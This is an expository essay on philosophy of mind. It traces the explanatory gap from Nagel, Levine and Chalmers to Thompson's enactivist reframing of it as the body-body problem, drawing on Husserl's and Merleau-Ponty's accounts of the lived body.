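# The Body–Body Problem: Enactivism's Reframing of the Explanatory Gap

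## The explanatory gap and the enactive approach to mind

The mind–body problem is the question of how minds, and especially conscious experience, relate to bodies and brains. In 2003, the philosophers Robert Hanna and Evan Thompson proposed replacing it with the body–body problem, the question of how a person's body, as that person lives it from within, relates to the same body as a living organism. Their proposal belongs to the enactive approach, a research programme in cognitive science that starts from the way living things keep themselves going. The proposal responds to the explanatory gap, which is that no physical account seems to make clear why a physical process comes with experience.

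### What it is like to be a bat

In this debate, "experience" has the narrow meaning that Nagel gave it in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). An organism has experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. McLaughlin, in *On the Problem of Consciousness*, finds earlier uses of the phrase in articles by Farrell (1950), Iris Murdoch (1951) and Timothy Sprigge (1971), but credits Nagel with spreading it through the philosophy of mind.

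Nagel chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experience, while a bat's main way of perceiving is foreign to us. Most bats find their way by sonar, emitting rapid high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. Physiologists can study how a bat's brain matches shrieks to echoes to work out the distance, size and motion of objects. Someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic, or catching insects in the mouth at dusk, learns at most what it would be like for a human being to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

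Nagel's main point was about what scientific reduction does, not the limits of human imagination. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as an electrical discharge, because how lightning looks to humans is not part of what lightning is. Science gets closer to the real nature of such things by leaving particular points of view behind. This approach seems to fail for experience, because how things are from the subject's point of view is what needs explaining. Nagel thought that physicalism, the view that mental states are states of the body, might still be true, but that nobody yet has the concepts to see how. He compared it to the claim that matter is energy, had a pre-Socratic philosopher made it.

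### Heat and pain

Levine named the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He began from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke about two identity statements, "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre). On Kripke's theory, both are necessarily true if they are true at all, yet both seem as though they might have been false. Kripke explained this impression in the case of heat by arguing that people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that causes the same sensation of warmth. This explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke took this as a reason to reject the identity of pain with a brain process. Levine compared the two cases and thought that the argument supported a weaker conclusion, about explanation.

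Before people knew what heat was, they understood it through its effects, such as expanding the mercury in thermometers and making some gases rise. Chemistry and physics show how moving molecules could produce these effects. Because the earlier notion of heat consisted entirely of this causal role, explaining the role leaves nothing about heat unexplained.

Pain has a causal role too. A sharp object pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite the C-fibres, and the firing of the C-fibres sets off avoidance. The identity statement explains this role as well as it does for heat. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres makes it fit that feeling any better than another. Even if the identity holds, it leaves the feeling of pain as a brute fact.

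One might reply that all explanations stop somewhere. Nobody derives the value of the gravitational constant from deeper laws, for example. Levine answered that brute facts are tolerable at the bottom level of physics, but experience occurs only in highly organized physical systems, and a materialist should expect whatever happens at that level to be intelligible in terms of lower levels. He admitted that he had no theory of what "intelligible" means here, so the argument is only as precise as that notion.

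The gap also limits what we can know about pain. Suppose that aliens behave just as we do when we are in pain, but have a hydraulic nervous system in which "D-valves" open where our C-fibres fire. If we understood why C-fibre firing feels as it does, we would know which of its properties an alien would have to share to feel pain. Levine argued that without this understanding, no evidence could show whether pain is C-fibre firing alone or can also be the opening of D-valves.

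None of this shows that materialism is false, and Levine said so. But according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work increasingly questions whether physicalism can meet the explanatory demand.

### Easy and hard problems

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) separated the explanatory gap from the "easy problems" of consciousness. These include explaining how we discriminate stimuli, integrate information, report our own mental states, direct attention and control behaviour, and how sleep differs from waking. Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two to work out. The problems are easy because each concerns a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and a mechanism that performs the function fully explains it. Biologists explained the gene in this way by showing how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information.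 Someone who accepted that explanation but still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood what "gene" means.

The hard problem is why performing these functions comes with experience at all. A person could accept a full account of how the visual system discriminates and reports red, and still ask why there is something it is like to see red, without seeming to make the same mistake.

The strongest version of the case does not depend on any particular theory of the brain. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) argued from two premises that no physical account explains consciousness. The first is that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and the second is that explaining structure and function does not suffice to explain consciousness. The support for the first premise is that a physical theory describes how things are arranged in space and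 time, what states they can be in, and how those states change, and from such truths one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics. The same reasoning would apply to any new structures and dynamics that a better physics introduced. Chalmers had already applied the point to proposals that appeal to chaos and nonlinear dynamics, which is relevant to enactivism because enactivists rely heavily on dynamical models.

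A familiar objection is that people once spoke of life in the same way, and biochemistry proved them wrong. Chalmers replied that the vitalists, who thought that living things needed a special vital force, doubted whether physical mechanisms could reproduce, grow and adapt. Those were questions about functions, and once biochemists had answered them, nothing remained for a vital force to explain. But nobody introduced experience as a hypothesis to explain behaviour. The case still depends on the second premise, and in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* Chalmers conceded that arguments for it eventually run out. The remaining support is closer to observation, since it seems plain that there is more to explain than the functions.

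Philosophers have three standard responses to the gap. Dualists hold that experience is something beyond the physical; Chalmers's version treats it as a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge, with its own laws connecting it to physical processes. Reductive materialists identify experiences with brain states. Many accept that we cannot deduce this identity from the physical facts, but deny that this makes experience non-physical. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, whatever fills those roles, so a being with nothing like human nerve tissue could be in pain.

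Much of the dispute among them concerns zombies, imagined beings that physically or functionally duplicate a conscious being but have no experience. Levine argued that functionalism also leaves an explanatory gap, even though it never identified pain with C-fibres. Given a complete functional description of pain, one can still ask why a system that satisfies it should feel anything. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which the whole population of China organizes itself to satisfy the description. Even then, it would be far from obvious that the nation was in pain.

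### The mind–mind problem

Functionalism was also the working philosophy of early cognitive science, which is where Thompson's criticism begins. According to *Mind in Life* (Thompson, 2007), the cognitive revolution of the 1950s made inner states respectable again after behaviourism by treating the mind as a digital computer. On this view, called cognitivism, thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to their form, and the brain carries it out in routines that are by nature inaccessible to awareness. Freud had also placed much of the mind outside consciousness, but his unconscious was bodily and emotional, while the cognitivist one was neither. Cognitivists focused on the mind's software and gave little importance to the organism's body.

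Computational theory gave researchers a way to explain how a brain could reason. It also left them with two things that could be called "mind": the unconscious computations, and the experience of the person whose brain performs them. Thompson takes this point from Ray Jackendoff, himself a computational theorist. In *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), Jackendoff called the question of how the two are related the "mind–mind problem". Computational theory answered neither this question nor the older one of how a brain can have experiences. Connectionism, which replaced symbols with networks of simple neuron-like units in the 1980s, widened the range of computational models but did little more to explain experience.

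The complaint is fair as far as it goes, though a computationalist could reply that any theory of unconscious processes faces the same problem and that cognitive science merely exposed it. Thompson's own view does not automatically escape the problem, because he too holds that most of our psychological and biological processes are in some sense unconscious. He differs in holding that these processes extend through the body and its surroundings and cannot be separated from emotion and action. This helps only if such processes, described as the activity of a living body, relate to experience more intelligibly than computations do.

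### Life as the starting point

Francisco Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the name "enactive approach" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991) to bring together several ideas. Living beings actively produce and maintain themselves. The nervous system generates its own patterns of activity, which stimuli modulate but do not determine. Cognition is skilful bodily action, and an organism's own activity helps to bring forth the world it deals with, rather than its brain copying a ready-made world. They also held that experience needs careful study in its own right, alongside the science of the brain.

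Enactivists call a system autonomous when its processes depend on one another to continue and together make the system a unit. A single cell is the clearest example. Its reactions build the membrane that encloses them, and the membrane keeps together the molecules the reactions depend on. If either fails, the other soon does too. Enactivists also count the nervous system as autonomous, because its neurons form a circular network that sustains its own activity.

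Autopoiesis, a concept that Varela developed with the biologist Humberto Maturana, is autonomy realized in chemistry. In *Life and mind*, Thompson (2004) lists three criteria that he takes to be necessary and sufficient for minimal life: there is a boundary, it contains a network of molecular reactions, and this network produces and regenerates both itself and the boundary. A cell maintains its organization only by continually replacing its material. It has to keep taking in matter and energy, so it depends on its surroundings even as it marks itself off from them.

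Autopoiesis by itself is all or nothing, since a cell either maintains its organization or disintegrates. Adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself according to whether conditions are getting better or worse for its survival, adds degrees. It lets a cell respond to worsening conditions before they kill it.

Sense-making is behaviour guided by what matters to a system, according to norms that arise from its self-maintenance. Thompson's example is a bacterium in water where the concentration of sucrose varies. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sucrose increases, then swims forward by rotating its flagella. Its sensing and movement depend on each other. The sucrose is really there in the water, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that needs it.

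Thompson calls this cognition in a minimal sense. The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that this usage confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson answered that any organism that stays alive is thereby adapted, whereas sense-making is the activity by which it stays alive. This separates the two ideas, but someone could accept the distinction and still reserve "cognition" for more demanding abilities. The choice of word matters less than it might seem, because Thompson does not infer that the bacterium has experience. In his view, sense-making shows autonomy but need not involve consciousness. Enactivists can therefore use the cell to account for norms and a rudimentary self, but they still have to account for experience.

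In *Mind in Life*, Thompson says he does not aim to close the explanatory gap by reduction. He suspects that part of the problem is how philosophers state it. Nagel had written that if mental processes are physical processes, then there is something it is like to undergo certain physical processes, and that how this could be so is a mystery. Thompson objects that this wording already opposes "mental" to "physical", treating one as experience and the other as mere mechanism, and that no account could connect two things defined this way. Nagel, Levine and Chalmers all ask, in one form or another, how there could be something it is like to undergo a physical process that is described without any mention of life or experience. Thompson's reframing of the gap as the body–body problem is meant to change that question.

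## The lived body and the physical body in Husserl and Merleau-Ponty

The concept of the lived body, one of the two terms of the body–body problem, comes from phenomenology, the study of experience as its subject lives through it. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded this tradition, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty developed its account of the body. Husserl used two German words for "body" to distinguish two ways in which a person's body can appear. The body as *Körper*, the physical body, is a material thing with size, weight and colour, and takes part in causal processes like any other thing. The body as *Leib*, the lived body, is what the person feels, perceives and moves with.

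Husserl worked out the distinction in *Phänomenologische Untersuchungen zur Konstitution*, usually called *Ideas II*. The book was not published until 1952, but Merleau-Ponty had read a typescript in 1939 (Moran 2010, *Revisiting Sartre's Ontology of Embodiment in Being and Nothingness*). Husserl's assistants Edith Stein and Ludwig Landgrebe had reworked the text, and recent scholarship suggests that Stein recast it to fit her own philosophical views, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*. A new edition of Husserl's own drafts, *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie* (2025), removes some of the doubt about which ideas are his. A draft from late 1912 already treats the body as a field of sensation, an organ of the will and a centre of orientation, so these ideas are Husserl's own.

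### One hand touching the other

Suppose someone picks up a cup of hot tea. Through her fingers she feels that the cup is smooth, hard and hot. She can also turn her attention to her hand and notice the heat in her fingers, some of which lingers after she puts the cup down. Husserl held that the same sensation can both present a feature of the cup and be something she undergoes in her hand. He called a sensation taken in the second way an *Empfindnis*, translated as "sensing". A sensing is located in the hand, but it is not a property of the hand in the way that roughness or colour is, since nobody can find the heat she feels by inspecting her skin.

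Now she puts down the cup and touches her left hand with her right. In passages from *Ideas II* that De Santis (2019) quotes in *Husserl on the “Lived-Body” in Ideas… III*, Husserl describes two sets of sensations. The sensations in her moving right hand present a soft, smooth object of a certain shape. She also has sensations in her left hand, where the right hand touches it. Describing the left hand as a mere physical thing leaves these out. Including them makes the hand a lived body, because it senses, rather than adding one more property to a physical thing. The cup has no such sensations, and neither does an arm that has gone numb overnight, which, as Zahavi remarks in *Husserl's Phenomenology*, could just as well be someone else's.

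She can then shift her attention and explore with the left hand, so that the right hand becomes the soft, smooth object. Husserl takes this reversal to show that the body she feels from within is the same body she touches from outside.

Merleau-Ponty added that the two roles never fully coincide. As Thompson explains in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, the two hands are never touching and touched in relation to each other at the same moment, but alternate between the roles. This is compatible with Husserl's observation that the left hand feels the touch while the right explores it, because feeling a touch is different from using it to explore something. When someone attends to the shape of her left hand, the sensations in her right hand present that shape to her, and she isn't examining the right hand itself. To examine the right hand, she has to explore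 it through the sensations in her left, and the left hand then stops being the object.

Husserl thought that nobody could have a lived body without touch. A being with only sight might see its limbs and move them at will, but they would look to it like things it happened to be able to move directly. Jean-Paul Sartre disagreed. According to Moran, he held that the ability to touch oneself is a contingent feature of human beings and cannot be the foundation for a study of the body. If Sartre is right, the example of the touching hands does not show what every possible subject must be like, though it still describes how human beings experience their bodies. Husserl also had an argument about perception that does not depend on self-touch.

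### The zero point and the "I can"

Husserl observed that everything in space appears near or far, to the left or right, above or below, and that the lived body carries the zero point from which these directions run. As the tea drinker walks around the table, the cup passes from her left to her right without moving. Throughout, she experiences her body as "here" and the cup as "there". The philosopher Shaun Gallagher finds a similar idea in William James, who called the body the origin of coordinates in experience.

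She cannot walk away from her body as she can from the cup. She sees some parts of it only foreshortened, and she cannot see her head at all. *Ideas II* therefore describes the body as a strangely incomplete thing, since the same body that lets her perceive everything else gets in the way when she tries to perceive it. The zero point need not be a literal point. In vision it seems to lie somewhere behind the eyes, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests feeling the underside of one's chin, which may then seem to be above the exploring hand.

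The lived body is also the only thing that she can move directly. She has to push or lift the cup with her hand to move it, but she can move her hand without moving anything else first. Husserl called her awareness of this power the "I can", which Thompson contrasts with Descartes's "I think". Even when she keeps still, she is aware that she could nod her head. Besides deliberate action, the "I can" covers movements that she usually makes without paying attention, such as breathing or playing a familiar piano piece, because she still experiences them as her own. Illness can turn the "I can" into an "I can no longer", and living through that change is different from knowing the doctor's explanation of it.

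### The far side of the cup

Husserl used the term kinaesthesis for a person's awareness of her body's position and movement while her attention is on something else. He used the idea to help explain how someone who walks around a cup, and sees a series of different shapes, can take them all to be appearances of one cup.

When someone walks around a cup, she sees its appearances as belonging to one object only if they are similar and pass into one another continuously. Similarity alone isn't enough, because the front of one sheet of paper can match the back of another perfectly and we still take them to be two sheets. Husserl argued that she can be aware of the continuity only if she is aware of her own movement. As she walks, she has two parallel series of experiences, one of moving her eyes, head and legs, and the other of the changing looks of the cup. She experiences them as linked by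 "if" and "then". If she leans to the left, then the handle will come into view, and if she lifts the cup and turns it over, then she will see the underside.

The side that faces her thus implies the others. She experiences the hidden far side as part of this cup because a particular movement would bring it into view. She may be wrong about the details, and the cup may turn out to be a stage prop with no back, but this could surprise her only if she had expected something. The "if" and "then" describe an order that she finds in her experience, not a causal law about muscles and retinas, and she can rely on that order without knowing that she has a retina.

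Husserl concluded that perceiving things in space presupposes a subject who is embodied and can move. This is a transcendental claim, that is, a claim about the conditions under which anything can appear in space at all. It seems circular, because it makes the body a condition for perceiving things in space when the body is itself a thing in space.

On Zahavi's account, Husserl distinguished the body a person perceives with from the body she attends to as an object. When she looks at her foot, the foot is an object, but she is also tacitly aware of the turn of her head and the movement of her eyes. This tacit sense of oneself as perceiving and moving is pre-reflective bodily self-awareness. It cannot itself be a perception of an object, because every such perception depends on it, and each act of bodily awareness would then require another, without end.

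The argument gives good reason to think that anyone who perceives things in perspective has a sense of being somewhere and of being able to move. It is less clear whether they must also have a physical body. A dreamer can see a cup from one side and walk around it without leaving her bed. Her physical body is in the bed, but it isn't the one that seems to be walking. Husserl was hesitant about how far a subject depends on its body. According to Zahavi, Husserl at first thought the subject could outlast its body in a state like dreamless sleep, but seems to have changed his mind in the early 1930s. Thompson later used the analysis of kinaesthesis to argue against zombies.

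### Merleau-Ponty's bodily subject

Descartes wrote that the self is not in its body as a pilot is in a ship, since the two are closely joined and form a unit, but he still counted them as two things. Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), wrote, "I am my body." He meant that the subject who perceives and acts is bodily, not that a person is only a complicated physical object. He thought that such a subject did not fit the usual division between mind and matter. Husserl had come close to this view, since he too held that we do not originally experience our bodies as objects.

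Merleau-Ponty added an account of how the body itself can be directed at things. Philosophers call such directedness intentionality and usually look for it in thoughts and perceptions. Merleau-Ponty found it in skilled movement and called it motor intentionality. In Thompson's example, someone who picks up a teacup finds it in relation to her hands rather than by its objective location, and she grasps it in the way that suits drinking from it. The cup looks like something to pick up only to someone with the skills to do so. The psychologist James Gibson later called such possibilities for action "affordances".

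Merleau-Ponty's claim is convincing as a description of what reaching for a cup is like. It doesn't show that the brain makes no use of objective locations, because the description would leave out any process that the person reaching is unaware of. The claim is strongest against theories in which she must first think about where the cup is and then send her hand there.

Reaching also requires many unplanned movements, such as the adjustments of the trunk and shoulders that keep the body balanced as the arm goes out. Merleau-Ponty called the organization behind these movements the *schéma corporel*, or body schema. The first English translation of his book used "body image" instead, which causes confusion because the two terms now have different meanings. Thompson, following Gallagher, uses "body image" for the body as a person attends to it, for example in a mirror. It usually covers only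 one part of the body at a time. The body schema is a set of sensorimotor principles that organizes perception and action without entering awareness.

Thompson objects that these two concepts leave out the most basic kind of bodily experience, pre-reflective bodily self-awareness. Someone reaching for her tea is not usually attending to her arm, so the body image does not capture her experience. The body schema doesn't capture it either, because it works without awareness, and she is aware of reaching.

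Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man's cane shows that the body one perceives with can extend beyond the physical body. A man who has just been given a cane feels it press against his palm and has to work out what it has struck. Once he is used to it, he no longer perceives the cane as an object, and feels the kerb at its tip. His physical body still ends at the skin, but the reach of his perception depends on his skill. The cane does not become a lived body in Husserl's full sense, because it has no sensings of its own, such as pain when it breaks.

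People who have lost an arm often continue to feel it, and Merleau-Ponty used these phantom limbs to criticize both physiological and psychological explanations. The physiological explanation is that signals from nerves in the stump produce the phantom. But numbing the stump does not always remove the phantom, and an emotion or a memory of the injury can bring one on. The psychological explanation is that the phantom is a memory of the arm, or a refusal to accept its loss, but then it is hard to see why cutting the nerves to the brain should abolish it. Combining the two explanations would help only if nerve signals and memories had some common ground.

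Merleau-Ponty found this common ground in the patient's readiness to act. A cup on the table still looks like something to pick up with the missing hand, because the patient's habits date from when the hand was there. Having a phantom arm means remaining open to actions that only that arm could perform. Merleau-Ponty therefore distinguished the habitual body from the body as it is at the moment. Nerve damage and memories can both affect this readiness, which explains why both matter. But his account cannot cover every case, because some people born without a limb also report phantoms, and they never acquired habits of using it.

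### How far Merleau-Ponty departs from Husserl

The philosopher Taylor Carman compared the two accounts in an article, *The Body in Husserl and Merleau-Ponty* (1999), and again in a book, *Merleau-Ponty* (2008). In the book, he treats them as opposed. He reads Husserl as holding that the lived body is a material thing with psychological content inserted into it, and Merleau-Ponty as holding that perception is a way of existing in the world, not an inner event.

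Parts of *Ideas II* support Carman. Husserl describes a self that *has* a body and moves it by its will. He also says that sensations are located in the body but that acts directed at objects are not. Someone who feels the shape of a cup has sensations of touch in her fingers, but her perception of the shape is not in her fingers, just as her thinking is not in her head. For Husserl, all consciousness is connected to the body, but only through its basis in sensation. Merleau-Ponty's motor intentionality is incompatible with this division, because the movement of the hand is itself directed at the cup.

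Heinämaa, in a review of *Merleau-Ponty*, replied that Carman's reading fits only the first two parts of *Ideas II*, where Husserl describes the living body as the natural sciences approach it. In the third part, he turns to the attitude people take towards one another in everyday life. In this attitude, we perceive a smile or a gesture as a meaningful whole, not as a movement with a mental state added. Husserl argued that this expressive body comes first in experience, and that scientists arrive at the two-layered compound of body and psyche only by abstracting from it. According to Heinämaa, Merleau-Ponty extended this idea from relations between persons to the relation between a perceiver and the material world.

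Two further pieces of evidence favour Heinämaa. Husserl wrote a draft in March 1913 on the personal world and its priority over the world of nature, so Stein did not add this idea. Even in the second part of *Ideas II*, Husserl says that the physical and sensing layers of the body can be separated only in abstraction, which is hard to reconcile with a body that is first a thing and then receives a mind.

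Carman therefore draws the contrast too sharply, but the two philosophers do differ. Husserl thought that perception requires a lived body and that the rest of experience depends on perception, but he did not claim that every experience is bodily. Merleau-Ponty made the bodily subject his starting point. He also brought phenomenology into closer contact with the empirical sciences, as his discussion of phantom limbs shows.

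### One body that appears in two ways

Husserl used the terms "lived body" and "physical body" for the same body, not for a felt body hidden inside a solid one. The tea drinker feels the touch in the same hand that she explores. Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, compares the two with the Necker cube, a line drawing that a viewer can see in either of two orientations. In ordinary life, the shift from lived to physical body often comes with exhaustion, clumsiness or illness, when people notice the body they had been relying on.

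The distinction also differs from the one between the first person and the third person, though people confuse the two. A person can take her own body as a physical thing. If a heavy object rests on her hand, she can disregard the pressure and pain and consider only that one body is pressing on another. Conversely, we perceive other people as lived bodies. We see that someone is impatient or in pain without first observing a physical thing and inferring that it has a mind. Husserl thought that we recognize others as subjects by their style of movement, even when they don't look like us. We do not feel their sensations, however. We may see how hard it is for someone to lift a heavy stone, but only the person lifting it feels the strain.

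Fuchs describes a doctor who greets a patient and sees an anxious gaze. The doctor then examines the patient's eyes as organs with an ophthalmoscope, and at that distance the gaze disappears. The doctor looks at another person both times, but sees a lived body first and a physical body afterwards. Hanna and Thompson (2003), in *The Mind-Body-Body Problem*, likewise hold that we can know the lived body in more than one way. We know it in the first person through our own feeling of being alive, in the second person through empathy, and in the third person by observing an animal.

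A difference in how the body appears does not settle what the body is. Husserl's method of description sets aside questions about what things are independently of how we experience them. A materialist could accept all of his descriptions and say that the lived body is the physical body as its own nervous system registers it. A dualist could say that sensings are states of a mind, which experiences them as located in the body.

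Phenomenologists have drawn different conclusions. For Sartre, as Moran reports, the body is either a thing among other things or that by which things appear to me, but cannot be both at once. He thought attempts to unite the two accounts face insurmountable difficulties. Fuchs starts from similar descriptions and concludes that these are two aspects of one living being. Hanna and Thompson go further and claim that an animal's mental and physical properties necessarily entail each other. This metaphysical thesis needs an argument beyond the example of the two hands. When someone touches one hand with the other, she learns that the hand that has weight also feels, but not why something with weight should feel anything.

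## Thompson's proposal to replace the mind–body problem

In a 1995 essay on Husserl, the philosopher David Woodruff Smith wrote that the traditional mind–body problem looks "hopelessly simplistic" from Husserl's standpoint. On this view, one must also ask how the body as a living organism relates to the body as a material thing. Smith called this the body–body problem, and thought that Descartes had suppressed it by reducing the body to the kind of mechanism seventeenth-century physics described. Hanna and Thompson quoted the remark at the start of their 2003 paper. The problem they posed had three terms, while Thompson's later versions have two and distinguish them differently.

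### One name for three things

Suppose the tea drinker is called Anna. Her name refers to a conscious subject who tastes the tea, a living and lived body that feels tired or lively and reaches for the cup, and a material thing with a certain weight and chemical composition. Hanna and Thompson asked how one thing can be all three, and called this the mind-body-body problem.

They preferred it to the traditional problem because they thought nobody could state the traditional one clearly. To ask how experience fits into a physical world, one has to know what "physical" means, and they used a dilemma from the philosopher Carl Hempel to question whether anyone does. If the word refers to what current physics describes, the history of scientific revolutions suggests the description is wrong in major respects. If it refers to what a true future physics will describe, nobody yet knows what that is.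 The dilemma affects dualists as much as materialists, since dualists say the mind is something over and above the physical.

Hanna and Thompson defined each term by how people find out about what it refers to, so that their question would not depend on a view about what mind and matter ultimately are. People pick out experience by reflecting on it, and the living and lived body by feeling, empathy or observation. The physical body is whatever contemporary physics, chemistry and biology investigate.

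This is a sensible way to define the terms, but materialists can use it too. They can say that experience reduces to what the contemporary sciences describe, and revise the claim as those sciences change. Hempel's dilemma therefore does not get rid of the traditional problem, and the three-term version is an improvement only if it leads to a better answer.

### The animal and its two aspects

Hanna and Thompson answered that the living and lived body is basic. They equated this body with the animal and treated the conscious mind and the physical body as two aspects of the animal, neither of which can exist or make sense on its own. On their view, a horse's pain belongs to the whole horse, not to its brain or to a medium-sized material object.

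Hanna and Thompson took their sense of "animal" from cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental capacities. An animal in this sense starts its own movements and adjusts them to what it picks up from its surroundings. It perceives, feels and has a bodily point of view. Humans, monkeys, dogs and birds clearly qualify, and Hanna and Thompson left the exact boundary to ethologists.

They defined a thing's "dual aspects" as two properties that meet six conditions. The first two are that the thing has each property intrinsically, meaning in its own right, and the third is that it has no other intrinsic properties. The two must also be different types of property, and neither may follow logically from the other. Finally, each must necessarily come with the other, but not because of logic or the meanings of words. A horse has many mental and many physical properties, so the definition makes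 sense only if each "property" stands for a whole set.

Philosophers often explain necessity in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Truths of logic hold in all of them, and laws of physics only in those that share our physics. Hanna and Thompson had in mind an intermediate kind of necessity, which covers every world that shares the actual world's underlying metaphysics, including some with different laws of physics. In all those worlds, an animal's mental and physical properties entail each other.

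In 2000, Nagel suggested that mental processes might necessarily be physical processes, though not by definition. Hanna and Thompson agreed that the link was necessary but objected to Nagel's treating it as identity. They argued that if neither kind of property reduces to the other, the two cannot be identical, though they may still be inseparable. Similarly, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but side length and angle size are different properties.

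In geometry, however, one can prove that a triangle with two equal sides must have two equal angles. Hanna and Thompson had no such proof linking pain to its physiology. They appealed to research on animal minds and to descriptions of bodily experience, which show at most that experience and animal bodies occur together in the cases we know. To show that the two *must* occur together, they relied on the claim that zombies are inconceivable.

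Their definitions also conflict. If neither aspect follows logically from the other, it is logically possible for an animal's mental properties to change while its physical properties stay the same. In a world where this happened, the statement that the two always go together would be false. But Hanna and Thompson said that such a statement is neither true nor false in worlds outside the range of their necessity.

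Hanna and Thompson's full position, which they called animalism, included two further claims. The first, which they left for later work, was that animals can move their bodies *because of* their conscious volitions. The second was that every conscious creature is literally identical with its living and lived body. From this identity they derived the animal embodiment principle: necessarily, a creature has experience if and only if it has an animate body. By "creature" they meant any finite being, so the principle does not apply to God.

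They supported the principle with what they called the feeling of life. At any moment Anna feels more or less lively throughout her body, and her heart rate, adrenaline and skin temperature vary with that feeling. They also thought the principle explained why people doubt that Block's imagined nation of China could be in pain, since the nation has no animate body, however well its citizens organize themselves.

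The strength of the principle depends on what "animate body" means. If it means a body with feelings and a point of view, it is true by definition that any creature with an animate body has experience, though the other half of the principle still rules out minds without bodies. If it means any living organism, the principle is much stronger and probably false, since it would imply that plants and bacteria have experience. Hanna and Thompson's account of animals fits the first reading. They did not require an animate body to be made of flesh, only to have the same causal powers as one that is, which matters for the question of machines.

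### From three terms to two

Hanna and Thompson had planned a joint book, but it became two separate books, as Hanna and Michelle Maiese explain in *Embodied Minds in Action* (2009). Hanna continued the metaphysics with Maiese. They argue that minds like ours necessarily extend through the whole living body, including its hormonal, immune and cardiovascular systems. They also grant that zombies are logically possible, which Hanna and Thompson had denied in their 2003 paper, and hold only that the nature of beings like us rules them out.

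Thompson began his book *Mind in Life* with Varela in the 1990s. He wants to give philosophers and scientists better resources for addressing the explanatory gap by bringing descriptions of experience together with biology and neuroscience. In the preface, he disclaims any new theory of consciousness or "new speculative metaphysical synthesis" of consciousness and nature.

Thompson had already restated the problem in a lecture published in 2004, where he replaced "physical" with "bodily" in Nagel's sentence about physical processes. If mental processes are bodily processes, then there is something it is like to undergo certain bodily processes. The question is then what it is for a physical living body to also be a lived body, and Thompson found it "tempting" to call this the body–body problem.

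Thompson wanted to replace the opposed terms in Nagel's sentence with two that have something in common, since both refer to ways of being a living body. Changing the wording doesn't explain anything, because one can still ask why certain bodily processes feel like something.

In 2005, Thompson described this as a gap between "two types within one typology of embodiment". He also quoted the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who had argued that nobody will make progress by equating mental states with brain states while the two sets of terms are incommensurable. Humphrey called for concepts with "dual currency", which apply equally to the mental and the material. Thompson's candidate was the activity of sensing and moving. When Anna feels for the handle of her cup, she experiences herself exploring it, and a neuroscientist can describe the same exploration as a loop through her brain, her hand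 and the cup.

Thompson's *Précis of Mind in Life* (2011) gives the most compact statement of the two-term problem. From outside, Thompson says, we can see a body as a material object or as a living thing with limbs, organs and regulatory systems. He finds no explanatory gap between these two views. The gap is between the living body and the lived body, which feels and acts intentionally. Thompson calls a gap absolute when its two sides have no common factor. This one is no longer absolute, because stating it requires mentioning life on both sides, but he says it "does not go away".

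Philosophers who take the gap to be absolute can accept it as a brute fact, close it by reduction or bridge it with a speculative extra ingredient. Thompson thinks these options make little sense for the body–body problem, because the lived body *is* the living body. More exactly, it is a dynamic condition of the living body, or a "performance" that the body enacts in living. Similarly, a dance isn't separate from the dancer's body, but it exists only while the body is dancing.

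Under Thompson's proposal, philosophers have to give an account of the lived body that combines biology with phenomenology, and scientists have to find out how processes in a living body can amount to a point of view, and so to experience. The scientists' task looks much like the hard problem, and critics dispute whether Thompson has done more than restate it.

### Where the line falls

Smith distinguished the organism from the material thing. The 2003 division put "living and lived" on one side and the physical body, including everything that biology studies, on the other. From 2004 on, Thompson instead divided the living from the lived, which he could do only because the meaning of "living" had changed. An animate body in the 2003 sense has an inner life by definition. A living body in the later sense is an organism as biology describes it, so even a bacterium has a living body.

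The animal embodiment principle therefore does not carry over to the later version. With the new meaning of "living", it would imply that bacteria have experience. Thompson argued against this in 2004, partly because experience seems to require a pre-reflective self-awareness that a single cell is unlikely to have. He thought this awareness probably depends on a nervous system. The later version thus allows for living bodies that are not lived, and needs an explanation of why some living bodies are lived and others are not.

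The two terms also came to stand for different things. In 2003, mental and physical properties were two sets of properties that an animal has. In 2004, Thompson described *Leib* and *Körper* as two ways in which one body appears, and denied that they were two properties in the dualist's sense. He no longer needed the six-part definition or its unusual kind of necessity, but in the 2003 account that necessity had guaranteed that experience and the body were inseparable. The later version is weaker and therefore easier to defend. It still makes a metaphysical claim about what the lived body is, namely that it is the living body.

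### Matter, life and mind as forms

Putting life on both sides of the gap helps only if life is more than a mechanism. Thompson turned to Merleau-Ponty's first book, *The Structure of Behavior* (1942), for such an account of life. Merleau-Ponty wanted to understand how consciousness relates to nature, and found in behaviour a third term that did not fit the opposition between them. What an animal encounters as a situation depends on how it is disposed to act, so it does not simply react to stimuli that exist independently of it.

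Merleau-Ponty analysed behaviour with the concept of form, also called structure. A form is a dynamic whole that can neither exist apart from its components nor be reduced to them. Forms exist even in lifeless matter. A tornado keeps its shape while air and water molecules pass through it, and a soap bubble remains stable under certain external conditions. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson uses the example of cooking oil heated in a pan. The oil at the bottom becomes hotter than the oil at the top, and once the difference is large enough, the oil starts to turn over in orderly rolls. Interactions between the molecules produce the rolls, which restrict how each molecule can move.

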